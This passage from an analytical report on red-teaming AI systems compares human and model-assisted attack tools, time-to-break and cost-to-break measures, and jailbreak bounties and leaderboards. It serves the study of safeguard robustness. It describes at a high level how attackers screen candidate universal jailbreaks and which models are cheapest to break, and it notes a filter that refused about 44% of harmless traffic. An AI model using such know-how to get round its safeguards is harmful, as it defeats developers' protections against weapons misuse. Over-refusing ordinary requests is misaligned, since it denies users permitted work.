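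The researchers assigned work more carefully in their main evaluation, in which everyone used the tool. Each contractor attacked four versions of the filter in random order, switching versions daily for 14 days so that everyone spent at least three days on each. Contractors did not know which version they were attacking, and the researchers rescaled the displayed score so that the passing mark always looked the same. They gave each version about the same number of working hours, instead of collecting the same number of examples against each, because some contractors might be better at attacking one version than another. Contractors clocked in and out, and the software clocked them out after five idle minutes.

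Ziegler and colleagues do not say whether they used the same procedure in the small experiment. Contractors could see whether they had the tool, and they said the task was much more frustrating without it. People who had got used to the tool may also have worked more slowly without it than people who had never had it. Either effect would make the tool look more useful than it would be to a new team.

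Working faster helps little if the successes are not real. Checkers judged that 46% of the 1,492 training passages contractors wrote without the tool contained an injury, compared with 62% of the 4,904 that contractors rewrote with it. The difference may be because the tool gave contractors a passage that already contained an injury.

Severe failures probably take longer to produce than the 26 minutes in the table, even with help. Contractors mostly submitted milder injuries, and one Redwood researcher needed about an hour with the tool to write an unambiguous death, though that is a single example.

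Redwood's contractors got the highlighting and the replacement lists together, so the experiment can't show which of them saved the time. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes an interface that separates the two. A person could rewrite a film review unaided, choose from lists of replacement words, or write freely with the important words highlighted. An attack program could also work alone.

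The program had the highest success rate, followed closely by people with either kind of help, and then by unaided people. The people's rewrites were more grammatical and natural than the program's and needed fewer queries to the target, although the people reported more effort. But the 532 examples in this pilot came from You and Lowd themselves, who knew what they hoped to find, and their study with outside participants had not yet begun.

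Both tools need a target that returns a score. An outsider attacking a chatbot sees only its reply, so they mainly suit developers who can look inside their own models and filters.

### Drafting examples for the person to edit

*Models in the Loop*, the source of the unassisted baseline of 4,863 seconds per validated fooling example, also tested a language-model assistant that drafts questions for workers. A worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage and pressed a button, and the assistant proposed a question with that answer. The worker could accept the question, change it, ask for another or ignore the assistant.

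The researchers compared twenty settings and collected 2,000 validated questions in each, 40,000 in total. Two settings had no assistant. In three, workers had an assistant but no target to beat. In the other fifteen, workers had an assistant and a bonus for fooling the target. In six of those fifteen, the software also suggested which words in the passage to ask about. The researchers did not tell workers how the assistant chose its suggestions.

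The assistant could draft many questions about the same answer, so the researchers tried three ways of choosing which to show:

- **Most probable first.** The worker sees the questions that the assistant itself rates as most likely. These tend to be well formed and simple.
- **Hardest first.** The software puts each draft to the target model and shows those where the target's answer has least in common with the intended one. Some of these drafts are hard, and some are just bad questions.
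- **Least certain first.** The software shows the drafts on which the target has least confidence in its answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The fastest assistant without answer suggestions was trained on earlier adversarial questions and showed the hardest drafts first. With it, people took 1,262 seconds (21 minutes) to produce each validated example that fooled the model. When it also suggested answers, they took 668 seconds (about 11 minutes). This was 3.9 and 7.3 times as fast as working without an assistant, which took 4,863 seconds. If the true baseline was nearer 4,200 seconds, as the earlier calculation suggested, they were 3.3 and 6.3 times as fast.

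The question-drafting assistant did not speed up workers, who took a median of 63.9 seconds per question with it and 61.5 without it. But 6.30% of their questions fooled the target with it, compared with 1.86% without it. When workers also got suggested answers, the median time was 44.2 seconds and 9.46% of questions fooled the target. Choosing an answer to ask about evidently takes up a good part of a worker's time.

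At $15 an hour, the 668 seconds of writing per success costs $2.78, compared with about $20 without an assistant. Checking also costs less, because each success takes about 11 questions instead of 54. With three 20-second judgements per question, checking costs about $2.64 per success. This is nearly as much as the writing, so a sponsor who uses a good assistant has about as much to gain from cheaper checking as from faster writing.

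Workers could fool the target without trying to, because they only had to accept or adapt a question it had already failed on. One group had no target to beat and no bonus, but its assistant showed the hardest drafts first. That group took 1,760 seconds per validated fooling example, well under half the time of unassisted workers who were trying to fool the target.

### The fastest setting did not train the best model

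The researchers trained a new model on each set of 2,000 questions and measured its F1 score on several tests. SQuAD is an ordinary reading test. Three others consist of questions that had fooled BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, listed from weakest to strongest. The last column is an average over twelve other reading tests. All the assistants in the table were trained on adversarial questions, and every worker except those in the first row had a target to beat.

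| Help for the worker | Seconds per validated fooling example | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | Twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary questions | 11,537 | 85.7 | 43.5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| None, adversarial questions | 4,863 | 85.0 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Questions, most probable first | 2,458 | 84.7 | 49.8 | 36.9 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Questions, hardest first | 1,262 | 83.3 | 49.4 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
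| Questions and answers, most probable first | 988 | 83.8 | 49.7 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Questions and answers, hardest first | 668 | 83.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The setting that took 668 seconds produced a model that scored 36.2 on the BERT test. When workers saw the most probable drafts first, the setting took 988 seconds and its model scored 40.3. On the twelve other tests, the model from the fastest setting scored 3.6 points below a model trained on adversarial questions that workers wrote without an assistant. None of the eighteen assisted settings beat the unassisted questions on those twelve tests or on the BiDAF test.

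The pattern also holds for assistants that had learned from other data. The study has five comparisons between hardest first and most probable first in which workers had a target to beat and everything else was equal. In all five, workers fooled the target faster with hardest first, and the model trained on their questions did worse on the twelve other tests. Some of the gaps are tiny, one only a tenth of a point, but chance alone would put all five on the same side only about one time in sixteen.

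*Models in the Loop* does not establish the cause. Drafts selected because one model fails on them may cluster around that model's particular weaknesses, or they may be worse questions. Even in the fastest setting, nine questions in ten did not fool the target model, so their quality strongly affects the model trained on them.

Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set reversed some of the decline in scores. The model from the 988-second setting then scored 59.7 on the twelve tests and 43.4 on the BERT test, compared with 60.1 and 34.1 for unassisted adversarial questions. The model from the 668-second setting also improved but scored lower, at 58.8 and 36.4.

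The comparison is slightly biased against the assistants because every setting produced the same number of questions. Workers who got suggested answers and the most probable drafts took a median of 38.5 seconds per question, compared with 61.5 without help, so the same wages would buy about 60% more questions. The study did not test whether the extra questions would close the gap. A sponsor who wants training data should therefore compare settings at equal cost.

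### Assistants and toolkits since 2022

The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) reports that AdaTest, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and people steer it with feedback, made users 5 to 10 times as effective at finding bugs. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) applied a similar idea to programs that interpret images. Users each did one round with the tool's suggestions and one without, and rated the round with suggestions as significantly easier. Of the users, 84.6% said they could not have found the same bugs with their existing tools. That is an opinion about tools they were not using at the time, so it is weaker evidence than a count of bugs per hour.

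In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to make generative AI systems fail, with and without AI assistance. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with assistance, and they made only somewhat more attempts.

The improvement was uneven, as 30 people did better with assistance, 6 did worse and 35 had no successes with or without it. Among the 36 who succeeded at least once, the average success rate must have risen from about 8% to 28%. Some of the 35 were probably unlucky, since a person who succeeds 4% of the time has a two-in-three chance of failing ten times in a row. But if assistance mostly helps people who already have some skill, it won't make up for a badly chosen team. A sponsor who uses a trial round to pick adversaries should let them use the tool in the trial, because a trial without it may pick different people from those who do best with it.

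How much people edit the suggestions may matter too. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 industry practitioners use a tool that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of a persona, an imagined user or attacker whom the practitioner describes. Those who edited the tool's prompts more tended to have more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.79. One person made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another, who wrote the most personas, made three edits and never succeeded.

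The correlation doesn't prove that editing causes success, because people who sensed that they were close may have kept editing. Every participant also performed between 15 and 21 actions, so anyone who wrote more personas had less time to edit. The study also doesn't measure how much time the tool saved, because participants always worked unaided first, for ten minutes, and used the persona tool last, for thirty minutes, when they had already practised.

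Several participants said the suggestions helped most when they were stuck, even if they didn't follow them. Some also found it easier to push toward sensitive content when they wrote about an invented character, and one explained that "Writing 'I' felt too close". Using a character might reduce the strain of red-teaming, although the researchers did not measure distress.

Professional red teams also spend more time writing code to connect attack libraries and scoring programs than probing the target, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). The paper describes a system that takes a goal in ordinary language and sets up the attacks itself, which its developers say cuts weeks of work to hours. In their case study, one run covered 68 goals with 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded.

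No other team did the same job by hand, so the reduction from weeks to hours is the developers' own estimate. The target was Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025, and the high success rate may be due as much to a weak target as to a good tool. This system mainly reduces the set-up cost, S, in the cost formula, because people choose the goals and a program makes the attempts.

### Testing whether suggestions narrow the search

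If every adversary gets suggestions from the same program, they may all find the same failures. A sponsor would then learn less from each success, even while paying less for it.

The evidence is mixed on whether software support narrows the search. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, the average number of strategies per person rose from 2.5 to 3.3 with assistance, but the group as a whole could still try fewer strategies if everyone took up the same ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), 18 people spent two hours looking for bugs in a language model. Some got a list of abilities to test, and others also got templates for producing test cases. Those with only the list often missed further bugs because their test cases lacked variety, even when they were testing the right thing. Templates can supply that variety, so software support does not always narrow the search.

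Redwood's results are indirect evidence that its tool didn't lead contractors to only a narrow set of failures. If it had, training on those failures should have protected the filter mainly against people who used the tool. But the time per success rose by about the same factor for contractors without the tool (2.2) as for those with it (2). The filter had also trained on unassisted attacks, so the improvement can't all be credited to the examples rewritten with the tool.

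Suggestions can also limit the harms that an exercise finds, as Feffer and colleagues argue the examples in a red-teamer's instructions do. In their simulations, attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a whole area of harm or one specific harm than when they named something in between. They did not measure how varied the attacks were. A sponsor who chose suggestions by success rate alone might settle on one specific harm and collect many versions of it.

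Deng and colleagues scored the variety of prompts by how many words they have in common. If four in ten words of a typical prompt also appear in another, the score is about 0.6. In automated tests with no human adversaries, prompts written from one fixed persona raised the average success rate from 15.3% to 25.7% but lowered the variety score from 0.592 to 0.580. Generating a new persona whenever one would suit the prompt better raised both measures above the baseline, to 22.3% and 0.632. The score takes little compute, but it is based on words rather than ideas, so prompts that use the same trick in different words would look varied.

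A better test is for people to sort validated successes into kinds without knowing which came from assisted work. The sponsor should then compare equal numbers of assisted and unassisted successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same paid hours produce 40 successes of 10 kinds without the tool and 100 successes of 12 kinds with it. If 78 of the 100 are of one kind and the other eleven kinds have two each, a random 40 of them would contain only about eight kinds. A sponsor looking for unknown weaknesses should still prefer the tool, because adversaries using it found two more kinds for the same wages. A sponsor buying a fixed number of training examples would get more variety without the tool, or could pay less for repeats.

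To make the comparison fair, the sponsor can use Redwood's method of giving each person assisted and unassisted days in random order against an unchanged target. It can then train one copy of the model on the assisted examples and another on the same number of unassisted ones, and have newcomers without the tool attack both. If the newcomers break the copy trained on assisted examples more easily, the tool's suggestions have left gaps in those examples.

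The trial should last longer than a single session, because a one-hour trial could easily miss a habit that takes a week to form. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which studied an extended version of AdaTest, found that people wrote more of their own tests in the first half of the study and relied more on the tool's templates in the second.

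## Time to break as a measure of robustness

Time to break depends on the attackers and their tools as much as on the target, so it is a fair measure of robustness only when the attackers and tools stay the same. Redwood's rewriting tool cut contractors' time per successful attack by more than a third, although the filter they were attacking had not changed. The attackers and tools were the same when Redwood found that adversarial training had doubled the time per successful attack.

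Time to break is the effort that attackers of a stated kind need to find a failure of a stated kind. A usable figure comes with a description of the attackers, their software, what they can see, what they earn and what counts as a break. An invented example is: "People with a year of paid red-teaming experience, using the public product and their own software at $100 an hour, needed an average of 30 hours to get detailed answers to eight of ten forbidden questions with one method." The average might rise to 300 hours if the attackers were beginners, or fall to three if one answer were enough.

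The sponsor also has to decide whether to measure time to break in working hours, which show what a break costs, or in calendar time, which shows how long the developer has to respond. If ten people each work 30 hours in one week, they spend 300 working hours but attack the target for only seven days.

### Estimating the rate

In the simplest model, breaks arrive at a constant rate, r per hour, however long the search has lasted. If attackers find k breaks in T hours, the best estimate of r is k ÷ T, and the average time to break is T ÷ k. Four breaks in 100 hours give an average of 25 hours. With so few breaks the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 92 hours.

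If attackers find nothing, k ÷ T is zero, which would wrongly imply that nobody could ever break the target. The model instead gives an upper limit on the rate. At a constant rate r, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. Any rate above 3 ÷ T would therefore have produced at least one break more than 95% of the time. This is called the rule of three, and the limits given earlier for unclaimed bounties come from it. After 300 hours without a break, the true average time to break could be 100 hours, 10,000 hours or more.

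### Attackers who give up

Suppose a sponsor pays five attackers for up to 40 hours each. One breaks the target after 5 hours, another after 15, and the other three fail after using all 40. Together they worked 140 hours for two breaks, so the estimated time to break is 70 hours. Averaging only the two successes would give 10 hours.

The three unfinished searches are censored observations, meaning the sponsor knows only that each would have taken more than 40 hours. Leaving them out hides improvements in the target. If the true average time to break is 70 hours, searches that succeed within the 40-hour limit take about 18 hours on average. If the developer makes the target ten times harder to break, far fewer searches succeed within the limit, but those that do take just under 20 hours on average.

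A sponsor can avoid assuming a constant rate by reporting the share of attackers who have not yet succeeded at each point in time. In the example, that share is 80% after 5 hours and 60% from 15 hours onward. The median time to break is therefore more than 40 hours, and the data can't show how much more.

Both methods assume that attackers stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. If those who are getting nowhere quit early, the remaining hours come mostly from more capable attackers, and the estimated time to break will be too short for the group as a whole.

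### Why the rate is rarely constant

Total hours don't reflect differences in skill among attackers. If 100 people each work 10 hours and none finds a break, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one break every 333 hours. But if only five of them had the skill to succeed, skilled attackers spent only 50 hours searching, and the upper limit for a skilled attacker is one break every 17 hours.

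Attackers also learn as they work, so the way hours are divided among them matters. If a break takes one person 30 hours of getting to know the target, ten people working 100 hours each might find it, but 100 people working 10 hours each will not, though both groups work 1,000 hours. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose in step with attempts, but they were counting thousands of ordinary successes by hundreds of people. That pattern may not hold in a search for one rare universal jailbreak.

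If two colleagues exchange notes and both succeed, the sponsor counts two breaks for one discovery. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people only need to obtain it, so the first break may take hundreds of hours and the second a few minutes. A sponsor should therefore report the time to the first break separately.

### Counting the hours in Anthropic's bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's January 2025 paper, shows how much work a defensible estimate takes. Anthropic had surrounded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with filters that screened inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, chosen mostly by having another Claude model score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. The researchers counted about 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at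 least three times.

Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one method. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. Anthropic told them how the system was designed. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

The logs show when each participant sent a query but not how long they spent thinking between queries, so the researchers divided time into equal blocks and credited a participant with a whole block if they sent at least one query during it. The estimated time depends on the length of the block. Someone who works for an hour and sends three queries, 20 minutes apart, gets credit for 15 minutes with 5-minute blocks and the full hour with 60-minute blocks. But with 60-minute blocks, someone who sends one query and leaves also gets credit for an hour.

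To choose the block length, the researchers surveyed participants partway through and asked how many hours they had worked. They paid $50 per reply and said that the payment did not depend on the answer. They then picked the length that brought the logged total for the 69 people who replied closest to the total those people had reported. Using that length for all participants, *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a mean estimate of 4,720 total hours, with a 90% interval from 3,241 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from the cautious, lower end of that range.

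The interval is wide because the researchers tested their method and found that the usual 90% interval would have been much too narrow. They measured uncertainty by redrawing the survey replies at random many times and recalculating the total each time. To test this, they split the replies 1,000 times, each time fitting the block length on 45 replies and predicting the hours of the other 24. The interval contained the true total nine times in ten only when they widened it to cover 99.9% of the recalculated totals.

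The estimate could still be too high if participants overstated their hours. They could also have run automated attacks, which would fill blocks without anyone working, but removing suspiciously fast queries changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

### What counted as a break

Participants submitted 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 17 that were not applicable, 9 on the wrong subject and 2 replaced by resubmissions, leaving 85. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a version of the model without safeguards. None of the 85 reports passed on all ten questions.

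Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours implies, by the rule of three, a rate of at most about one every 1,570 hours. For 3,241 hours, the limit is about one every 1,080 hours.

The bound depends on three decisions about what to count. The first was to exclude a report that seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had set up the test system, and excluded it because the filters had worked. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the filters, but an attacker would not care which part of the product had failed. Counting it gives one break in 4,720 hours and raises the 95% limit to about one every 1,000 hours.

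The number of questions required matters more. Nine reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions, so if seven had been enough, there would have been nine breaks, or one every 520 hours. But when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. They also read some of the high-scoring answers and found that many contained related information without the steps needed to cause harm, so the lower pass mark probably overstated what participants had achieved.

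Time to break also depends on the choice of questions. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Ten questions like the easiest would probably have produced a much shorter time to break. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

The level of pay also makes it harder to judge robustness from the hours spent. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, compared with the $139 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid specialists. Participants could also be paid for half-detailed answers, and the researchers accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The 1,570 hours therefore reflect a mixed group of people who worked about 26 hours each on average, and a team of well-paid specialists might need far less time.

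### The public challenge that followed

Anthropic opened its public challenge days after the paper appeared, and one of the four winning teams found a universal jailbreak within eight days. This contradicts the paper's result less than it seems to.

| | Bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 339, open to the public |
| Task | Ten questions, with one resubmission | Eight levels, one question each |
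| Recorded effort | About 4,720 hours | Over 300,000 chats |
| Universal jailbreaks | None, after one exclusion | One, and one borderline |

The systems also differed. The bounty's filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a lighter version, aimed at chemical weapons, that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The challenge probably used filters closer to the lighter version, since the researchers had already described the older one as impractical. A filter that blocks nearly half of all harmless requests will also block many attacks, so time to break means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

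Even identical systems could have produced both results by chance. If each chat in the challenge took a minute, which is a guess, participants spent 5,000 hours and found one clear universal jailbreak. At that rate, a 4,720-hour search would find nothing 39% of the time.

The researchers had also re-run a sample of queries from the bounty against several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude without filters and 0.5% against the filters that participants had faced. They succeeded even less often against newer filters that refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. However, participants had written the attacks to beat the older filters. As the researchers point out, nobody had tried to beat the newer ones, so the test is weak evidence of how long those would last.

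### Expert times from the UK AI Security Institute

A few experts can measure time to break much faster than a crowd can. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer biological misuse requests reliably, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. By the time of the report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

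Seven hours is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes, but each figure is a single timing. If breaks occur at a constant rate, a single time of seven hours is consistent with a true average of 2 to 280 hours, and one of 10 minutes with an average of 3 minutes to more than 6 hours. The two timings alone are only just enough to show that the second system was harder to break. The team's need for a new method is better evidence, because it means the developer had blocked the public attacks the team tried first.

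The 10 minutes also exclude the time other people had spent discovering the public attack. The comparison therefore mixes the time needed to repeat a known break with the time needed to find a new one.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. For the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Because developers concentrate their defences on a few subjects, a single time for a whole model can be badly misleading.

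A model's general ability is a poor guide to its robustness, so robustness has to be tested directly. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with their resistance to attacks from a Gray Swan contest, and ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes improvements in robustness mainly to how much developers spend on safeguards.

Attackers also improve, so the longer times may understate how much the safeguards improved. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders made progress. Returning attackers also bring experience, and according to OpenAI, the institute has tested the company's biological safeguards continuously since May 2025, instead of once per launch. As in repeated contests, including an unchanged model each time would separate the attackers' improvement from that of the safeguards.

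### Hours and results from 2026 releases

The institute took six hours to break the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The Decoder reports that the resulting universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and there is no equivalent figure for the updated ones.

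For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. These are hours on graphics chips, measured in units of the older Nvidia A100, and they can't be added to or compared with human hours. They also measure only effort, so calculating a time to break would require knowing how many jailbreaks the search found, and when.

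Refusal rates are easier to publish than time to break. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were an independent draw from those tests, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to break Astra and between two and three to break Sol. But real attackers change their approach after each refusal, and OpenAI chose the test requests. The refusal rates therefore show that Astra resists a particular set of attacks better than Sol does, but not how long it would hold out against a person.

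### Cost to break on the AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, expresses time to break in dollars on its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 against four models and counted those that met their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

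They then estimated what a thrifty attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. The cost is roughly:

Cost to break = price per test × tests per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first round. The attacker runs an average of 17.5 tests per candidate, at a cost of about 88 cents. If one candidate in 100 is universal, a break costs about $88. The estimate rises if most of the successes are variations on one idea, because an attacker is less likely to find that idea.

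The table gives the estimated cost for each area.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

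The researchers found no universal jailbreak in 12 of the 20 cases. They treated these as censored and applied the rule of three, so $14,200 is a lower bound and can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, but that compares an estimate with a lower bound, so the true gap for this kind of attacker could be far larger.

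The dollar figures depend heavily on how the attacker works. An attacker who skips the first round and tests every candidate in full would pay five to eleven times as much in the eight cases with a dollar estimate. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 expert-made candidates (77%) were universal in at least one area, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). The published costs assume random search, so an expert would probably spend much less on tests, though the expert's time would add to the cost. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the costs changed but the models stayed in the same order.

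The costs cover only the use of the models, not wages, and apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The candidates were fixed in advance, so the test does not cover attackers who study each refusal and adjust. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

The results for GPT-5.5 show how much that exclusion matters. Timm and colleagues tested it in the week of 29 June 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any area, but the institute's experts had already broken its cyber safeguards in six hours, which would cost about $830 at $139 an hour. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, and the institute's team had years of practice that a newly hired specialist would lack. Still, people who adapt their attacks can break a model's safeguards within a working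 day even if the model passes a test of known attacks.

### How far time to break predicts misuse

A short time to break doesn't necessarily mean misuse is easy. UK AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer may not reflect the risk, because the answer might be wrong or a novice might be unable to use it. The institute also expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Real attackers may have their accounts banned partway through and, unlike Anthropic's participants, aren't told which answers are correct.

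*Constitutional Classifiers* uses a simple model of a project with many steps, which it calls illustrative, to connect its result to harm. The model assumes that an attacker would get a detailed answer for 60% of the steps, as the study's most successful participant did. For a project with ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Independence is the model's weakest assumption, because an attacker who fails at one step can try again or look for the answer elsewhere.

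Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can look for a weaker model, which also limits how much a long time to break protects the public. Someone who wants help with chemical weapons has no reason to spend $14,200 on Claude Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 costs $102 and its answers are good enough. Public safety therefore depends on the shortest time to break among all the models capable of helping, including those whose weights anyone can download. A longer time to break still helps the company that runs the better-defended model by reducing misuse of that model.

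A delay can be useful even if every safeguard eventually fails. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily exploit it. Governments and companies can use that period to prepare.

The protection this delay gives also depends on how quickly the developer repairs each break. Suppose, with invented figures, that a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find and that attackers together spend 200 hours a week looking, so a new one appears every five weeks on average. If the developer finds and fixes each one within a week, at least one works about 18% of the time. If fixing takes ten weeks, at least one works about 86% of the time. Under this model, halving the repair time protects users as much as doubling the time to break, so a sponsor should record how long each reported jailbreak keeps working.

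## Training data written by models or by people

People or language models can write the adversarial examples that a developer trains on, and models often do it for much less money. A sponsor choosing between them needs to know which data make the trained model harder to fool for the same money. The best test is to have new people attack the trained model.

### How models supply adversarial examples

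The simplest method is paraphrase, in which a model rewrites examples that people wrote, changing the names and setting but keeping the feature that made the target fail. A model can also write new examples, which software then filters, for example by keeping only those the target gets wrong.

Language models can also write training data from a list of rules. Anthropic trained the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* this way, using a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the newest method, an attacker model writes examples while the target model is still training, so the attacks change as the target improves.

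In all four, people still write the examples that the model paraphrases or imitates, draw up the rules, and often check the results.

### Testing people against a model trained on synthetic questions

The clearest before-and-after test is *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). It started with the 87,599 ordinary questions in SQuAD and the 30,000 adversarial questions that people had written for *Beat the AI*. It trained a question-writing model on the adversarial questions and 10,000 of the ordinary ones, then used that model to produce 314,811 new questions.

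Crowdworkers then tried to fool four versions of the answering model. The researchers assigned workers to versions at random, hid which version each worker faced, and capped each worker at 50 questions. An expert checked every apparent success. The last column shows the average time per question divided by the share of all questions that fooled the model.

| Training data | Fooling rate, averaged over workers | Share of all questions that fooled the model | Seconds per question | Seconds per success |
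|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 20.7% | 21.4% | 97.4 | 455 |
| Plus 30,000 human adversarial questions | 17.6% | 15.5% | 95.9 | 619 |
| Plus 314,811 model-written questions | 8.8% | 6.7% | 112.6 | 1,681 |
| Plus 1.5 million more model-written questions | 12.3% | 9.2% | 85.2 | 926 |

Training on the first batch of model-written questions halved the rate at which people fooled the model and raised the time they needed per success from about 10 minutes to 28. At $15 an hour, the cost per success rose from $2.58 to $7. The model also improved on nine of twelve other reading tests, so its gains were not limited to questions written to fool it.

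The extra 1.5 million questions did not help. The rate was higher than 8.8%, which might be due to chance because only 30 to 40 workers attacked each version, but the result gives no reason to pay for nearly six times as much data.

The improvement is partly due to the 30,000 human-written questions, because the program that wrote the synthetic ones had learned from them. The researchers did not train a version on additional human questions, so the experiment shows that synthetic data helped, but not that it helped more than spending the same money on people would have.

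### Redwood's paraphrases

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research used paraphrasing to expand a small set of human-written examples for their injury filter. Contractors had written 1,492 story excerpts. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite each excerpt until they had 5 to 10 versions that the filter did not flag. People then labelled the resulting 12,514 versions.

The labellers found an injury in 21% of the paraphrases and 46% of the originals. Paraphrasing still produced nearly four times as many injurious examples, about 2,630 compared with 690. The filter had correctly let through the other 79% of the paraphrases, so those examples were probably less useful for training it.

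Labelling accounts for most of the cost. If a label takes 20 seconds, it costs about 8 cents at $15 an hour. Each injurious paraphrase took nearly five labels, or 40 cents, and each injurious original took about two, or 18 cents, plus the time spent writing it. Ignoring the cost of running GPT-3, paraphrasing is cheaper if a person spends more than about 50 seconds writing per confirmed injury, as Redwood's contractors almost certainly did.

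Ziegler and colleagues trained four versions of the filter, adding the handwritten examples, then the paraphrases, then the examples that contractors rewrote with the software tool. Each version took contractors longer to fool than the one before. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes to fool the first version and 26 minutes to fool the last. The researchers show the times for the middle two versions only in a chart, so they don't state how much of the increase came from the paraphrases.

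All four versions trained on 166,210 excerpts, because the researchers removed one ordinary excerpt for each adversarial one they added. The gain therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount. But the researchers compared the paraphrases with ordinary story text, not with 12,514 more human attacks. Each round also built on the last, so the results don't show how well the paraphrases would have worked alone.

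Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, and failed. The model was meant to learn by being rewarded for successful attacks, but no program could reliably tell whether a text described an injury. Any program that could would have been a better filter than the one under attack. Ziegler and colleagues instead trained two filters on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for text on which the filters disagreed. Often they disagreed because one had flagged a harmless sentence rather than because the other had missed an injury. The attacker also kept writing much the same thing. The researchers dropped the idea without collecting careful data on it.

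### Model drafts and human labels

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had a model do most of the writing and people judge the results. They started from MultiNLI, a standard human-written dataset for natural language inference, and selected the quarter of its examples on which a trained model's confidence had varied most during training. For each of these, they found four similar examples with the same label and had GPT-3 write more in the same pattern. They then used software to keep the half of the drafts that seemed most likely to make the model's confidence vary again.

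Two crowdworkers then reviewed each of 118,724 drafts, which they could label, revise or discard. About 91% were kept, giving 107,885 examples, of which the workers had revised only 3.5%. The researchers had asked for minimal changes because, in pilots, workers who revised freely reintroduced the stock phrases that make human-written data predictable.

The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly by RoBERTa models trained on different datasets. HANS detects models that rely on words shared between two sentences, Diagnostics is a hand-picked set of language problems, and BIG-Bench combines four inference tests.

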